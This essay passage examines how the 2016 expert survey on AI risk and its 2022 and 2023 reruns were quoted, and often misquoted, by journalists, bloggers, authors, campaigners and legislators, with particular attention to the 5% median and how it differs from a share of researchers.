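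Grace also wrote that the median researcher gave AI a one in twenty chance of being extremely bad "on net". This correctly describes a typical researcher's answer, but it omits the assumption that HLMI will exist, which several later writers also left out. Grace thought the figure "worthy of special note" because the people giving it were scientists judging a project they knew well.

### Was 5% good news?

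The press was mostly interested in other findings. The abstract of the paper by Grace and colleagues lists dates by which AI would outperform people at translating languages (2024), driving a truck (2027) and working as a surgeon (2053), but doesn't mention the answers about risk. Altmetric, a company that tracks online discussion of research, ranked the paper the 16th most discussed of 2017.

AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs that covered the survey and briefly describes each piece. Most pieces summarized the forecasts or discussed what automation would do to jobs. Those that mentioned the 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome usually described it as low. According to the list, the *Daily Mail* and the Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* presented it as relatively good news, and *New Scientist* described it as less alarming than the high chance of major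 social change. The website TechRepublic expressed more concern, writing that the world should guard against a global catastrophe from AI.

An article missing from the list took the opposite view from the *Daily Mail*. In the online magazine Inverse, Gus Lubin's *There's a 5% Chance A.I. Leads to Extinction-Level Disaster* called the 5% "the scary part". Lubin reported all five medians correctly and said they concerned the effects of HLMI, but the headline omits that condition and presents the surveyed researchers' median estimate as the actual chance of disaster.

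Lubin also wrote that respondents wanted more safety research because they were "facing this risk". The survey didn't establish that connection, because it asked about risk and safety research separately and its definition of safety research included work with no link to extinction. Lubin noted that respondents had not explained how AI could go so wrong, so the article instead cited warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about an arms race in autonomous weapons. It didn't mention Russell's argument, which was the survey's only account of how things could go wrong.

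### Alexander's review and the 14% estimate

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, paid more attention to the risk answers than most journalists did. He disclosed that Grace was then his girlfriend, but his review did not simply favor the survey or the case for worrying about AI. He noted that most respondents called Russell's problem important while few thought it especially valuable to work on, and concluded that only a very small minority saw an emergency. He suggested that respondents might believe the problem is real but see little point in working on it yet, or that they might be like people who accept an argument for giving most of their money to charity but don't act on it.

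Alexander thought the survey had refuted the claim that real AI researchers don't believe in safety research. He added that he couldn't yet say most of them wanted more of it, because only 47% did, and guessed that the share might pass 50% in the next survey. In the 2022 rerun it was 69%.

Alexander's review gave the median for a "more or less neutral" outcome as 40%, but the paper has 20%. He may have subtracted the other four medians from 100%, though the five correct medians add up to only 80%. He then compared these medians with the means from Müller and Bostrom's survey and concluded that the 2016 respondents looked much like the earlier survey's most-cited researchers. That conclusion was right, even though he had compared medians with means. The 2016 means for the two bad outcomes were 14% and 9%, and the most-cited researchers' means were 13% and 8%.

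Alexander also combined three results into an estimate of his own:

- 50% of experts gave at least a 10% chance to HLMI within ten years.
- About 40% thought the argument for explosive progress more likely right than wrong. (He counted half of those who had answered "about even".)
- 70% thought Russell had a good point about badly chosen goals.

Multiplying the three shares gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14. Alexander therefore suggested that about 14% of experts believed AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile".

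Multiplying the shares works only if the three opinions are unrelated. Alexander acknowledged that he did not have the individual answers and was making a naive calculation. If the opinions are related, the overlap could be anything from 0% to 40% of experts. The description also overstates the answers, since the 70% had not said that AI was likely to be hostile.

Within a year, the survey was being cited without these qualifications. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published a report on AI that set aside superintelligent machines and called the technology's real risks "far more mundane". *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a reply from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, cited the survey as evidence that the Lords had overlooked a serious risk. It states that "when the numbers are crunched" 14% of experts believe AI might be soon, superintelligent and hostile. The wording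 is almost identical to Alexander's, but the post presents the estimate as a survey result without mentioning the multiplication or the assumption behind it.

### Ord's *The Precipice*

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cited the survey in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He called the survey perhaps "the best window into what those working on AI really believe" about existential risk from AI.

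Ord reports two of the three main findings accurately. He writes that 48% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority and 12% wanted less, which matches the paper's text. He also writes that half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which is a correct explanation of the median and clearer than most.

His third figure is less accurate. Ord says that 70% "agreed with" Russell's broad case for thinking advanced AI could be dangerous, though respondents had only judged whether it points at an important problem. He also doesn't mention in this passage that 63% thought the problem less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. The omission matters because Ord is describing what people in the field really believe, and his readers learn that researchers accepted the argument and wanted more safety research, but not that most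 saw little urgency in the problem.

Ord finds the 5% figure the most remarkable of the three. He asks in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would see a one in twenty chance that "the field's ultimate goal would be extremely bad for humanity". This is a good answer to the newspapers that had found 5% reassuring, because few people would accept those odds of extinction from any other project. However, Ord assumes that researchers in other fields would give lower numbers, and he cites no comparable survey of, say, virologists or nuclear physicists. Calling the respondents "leading" is also generous, because the survey went to every author at two conferences and the sample leaned toward less cited researchers.

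### Did 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe?

The most common error in citing the survey has been to report a typical researcher's probability as a share of researchers. Alexander made it in 2021 on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, where *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* states that Grace and colleagues "surveyed 1634 experts, 5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The first number is also wrong, because the team contacted 1,634 researchers and only 352 responded. Alexander had reported both results correctly in 2017. The slip was easy to make, since his previous sentence gave the probabilities from Müller and Bostrom's survey and this one switched to a percentage of people.

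An example with 100 researchers shows why the two statements differ. If five of them are certain of disaster and the other 95 rule it out, then 5% of the group expects disaster and the median answer is 0%. If all 100 give disaster a 5% chance, then none of them expects it and the median answer is 5%.

The 2016 answers varied much more than those of either group, but the second group is the better guide. The relevant figure for how many researchers expected a catastrophe is the 3% who gave it at least even odds.

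AI Impacts corrected the error in a March 2023 post on how respondents to the 2022 rerun had divided their probabilities. It explained that the median refers to the researcher "right in the middle of the opinion spectrum" and that the mistaken version would be "much less alarming", which is unusual for an error in a statistic about danger.

Similar errors continued. The Independent's report on the 2023 rerun, *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, said that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. The 48% covers only the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and it counts those who gave 5% *or more*. These optimists were 68% of the sample, so the 48% amounts to about a third of all respondents. Among all respondents, at least half gave 5% or more.

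### The reruns replace the original

The 2022 rerun soon replaced the original survey in public debate. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of it, nine of them from 2023 and five of those in the *New York Times*. In 2017, journalists had used the first survey mainly to write about which jobs machines would take and when, but they used the rerun to write about whether AI was too dangerous to build at the current pace. Examples include "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us" in the *Times*, "The case for slowing down AI" in *Vox* and "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety" in *Politico*.

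The 2023 rerun brought more headlines in early January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which included criticism of the survey, described them all as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. IT Brew (2024) began its report with mock relief that experts "only offered an average estimate of 5%" and then asked whether 5% was good or bad. That "average" was the median answer to the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the mean was much higher, at about 16%.

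Campaigners have tended to choose other numbers from the same surveys. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, gives the 2022 mean of 14% before the median of 5%. For 2023 it reports only means, which range from 14% to 19.4% depending on the question. It also says that 82% of researchers in 2022 believed "the control problem is important". That figure includes everyone who called Russell's problem at least moderately important, which was the mildest positive answer.

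Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI with current methods would kill everyone. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page in the book's online material, opens with another figure from 2022, that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The figure is accurate, but the page describes the respondents as attendees of the two conferences, when the survey had selected published authors. The page also quotes individual scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who put the risk at more than 50%, and Yoshua Bengio, who put it at around 20%.

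The same page includes an objection to single probabilities of doom, including those it quotes. One person may give a high number because they think nothing can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. The objection applies equally to the 2016 question, which didn't cover what precautions respondents expected society to take, so two researchers who agreed completely about the technology could have given different answers because they disagreed about politics.

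Lord Strasburger also cited the 2022 survey in the House of Lords on January 29, 2026, when he spoke in favor of a moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that a majority of the AI researchers surveyed had given at least a 10% chance to superintelligence causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the survey, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, just short of a majority. His claim fits better with a separate question about human inability to control AI. The median answer to that question was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more. But AI Impacts put the question to only some of the respondents, and it concerned "future advanced AI systems" rather than superintelligence.

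By September 2026 the argument relied less on surveys. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a public dispute that began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. His estimate is more definite than the 2016 median because it has a specific outcome and deadline and isn't conditional on HLMI existing. But it is one person's judgment and can't show what researchers in general think.

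The 2016 figures now serve mainly as a baseline. The survey closed a year before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and more than six years before ChatGPT was released, so its answers can't have been a reaction to either. AI Impacts prints many of them beside the 2022 results for this reason. However, PauseAI's 14% for 2022 isn't comparable with the familiar 5% for 2016, because the first is a mean and the second a median. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that the perceived risk had almost tripled.
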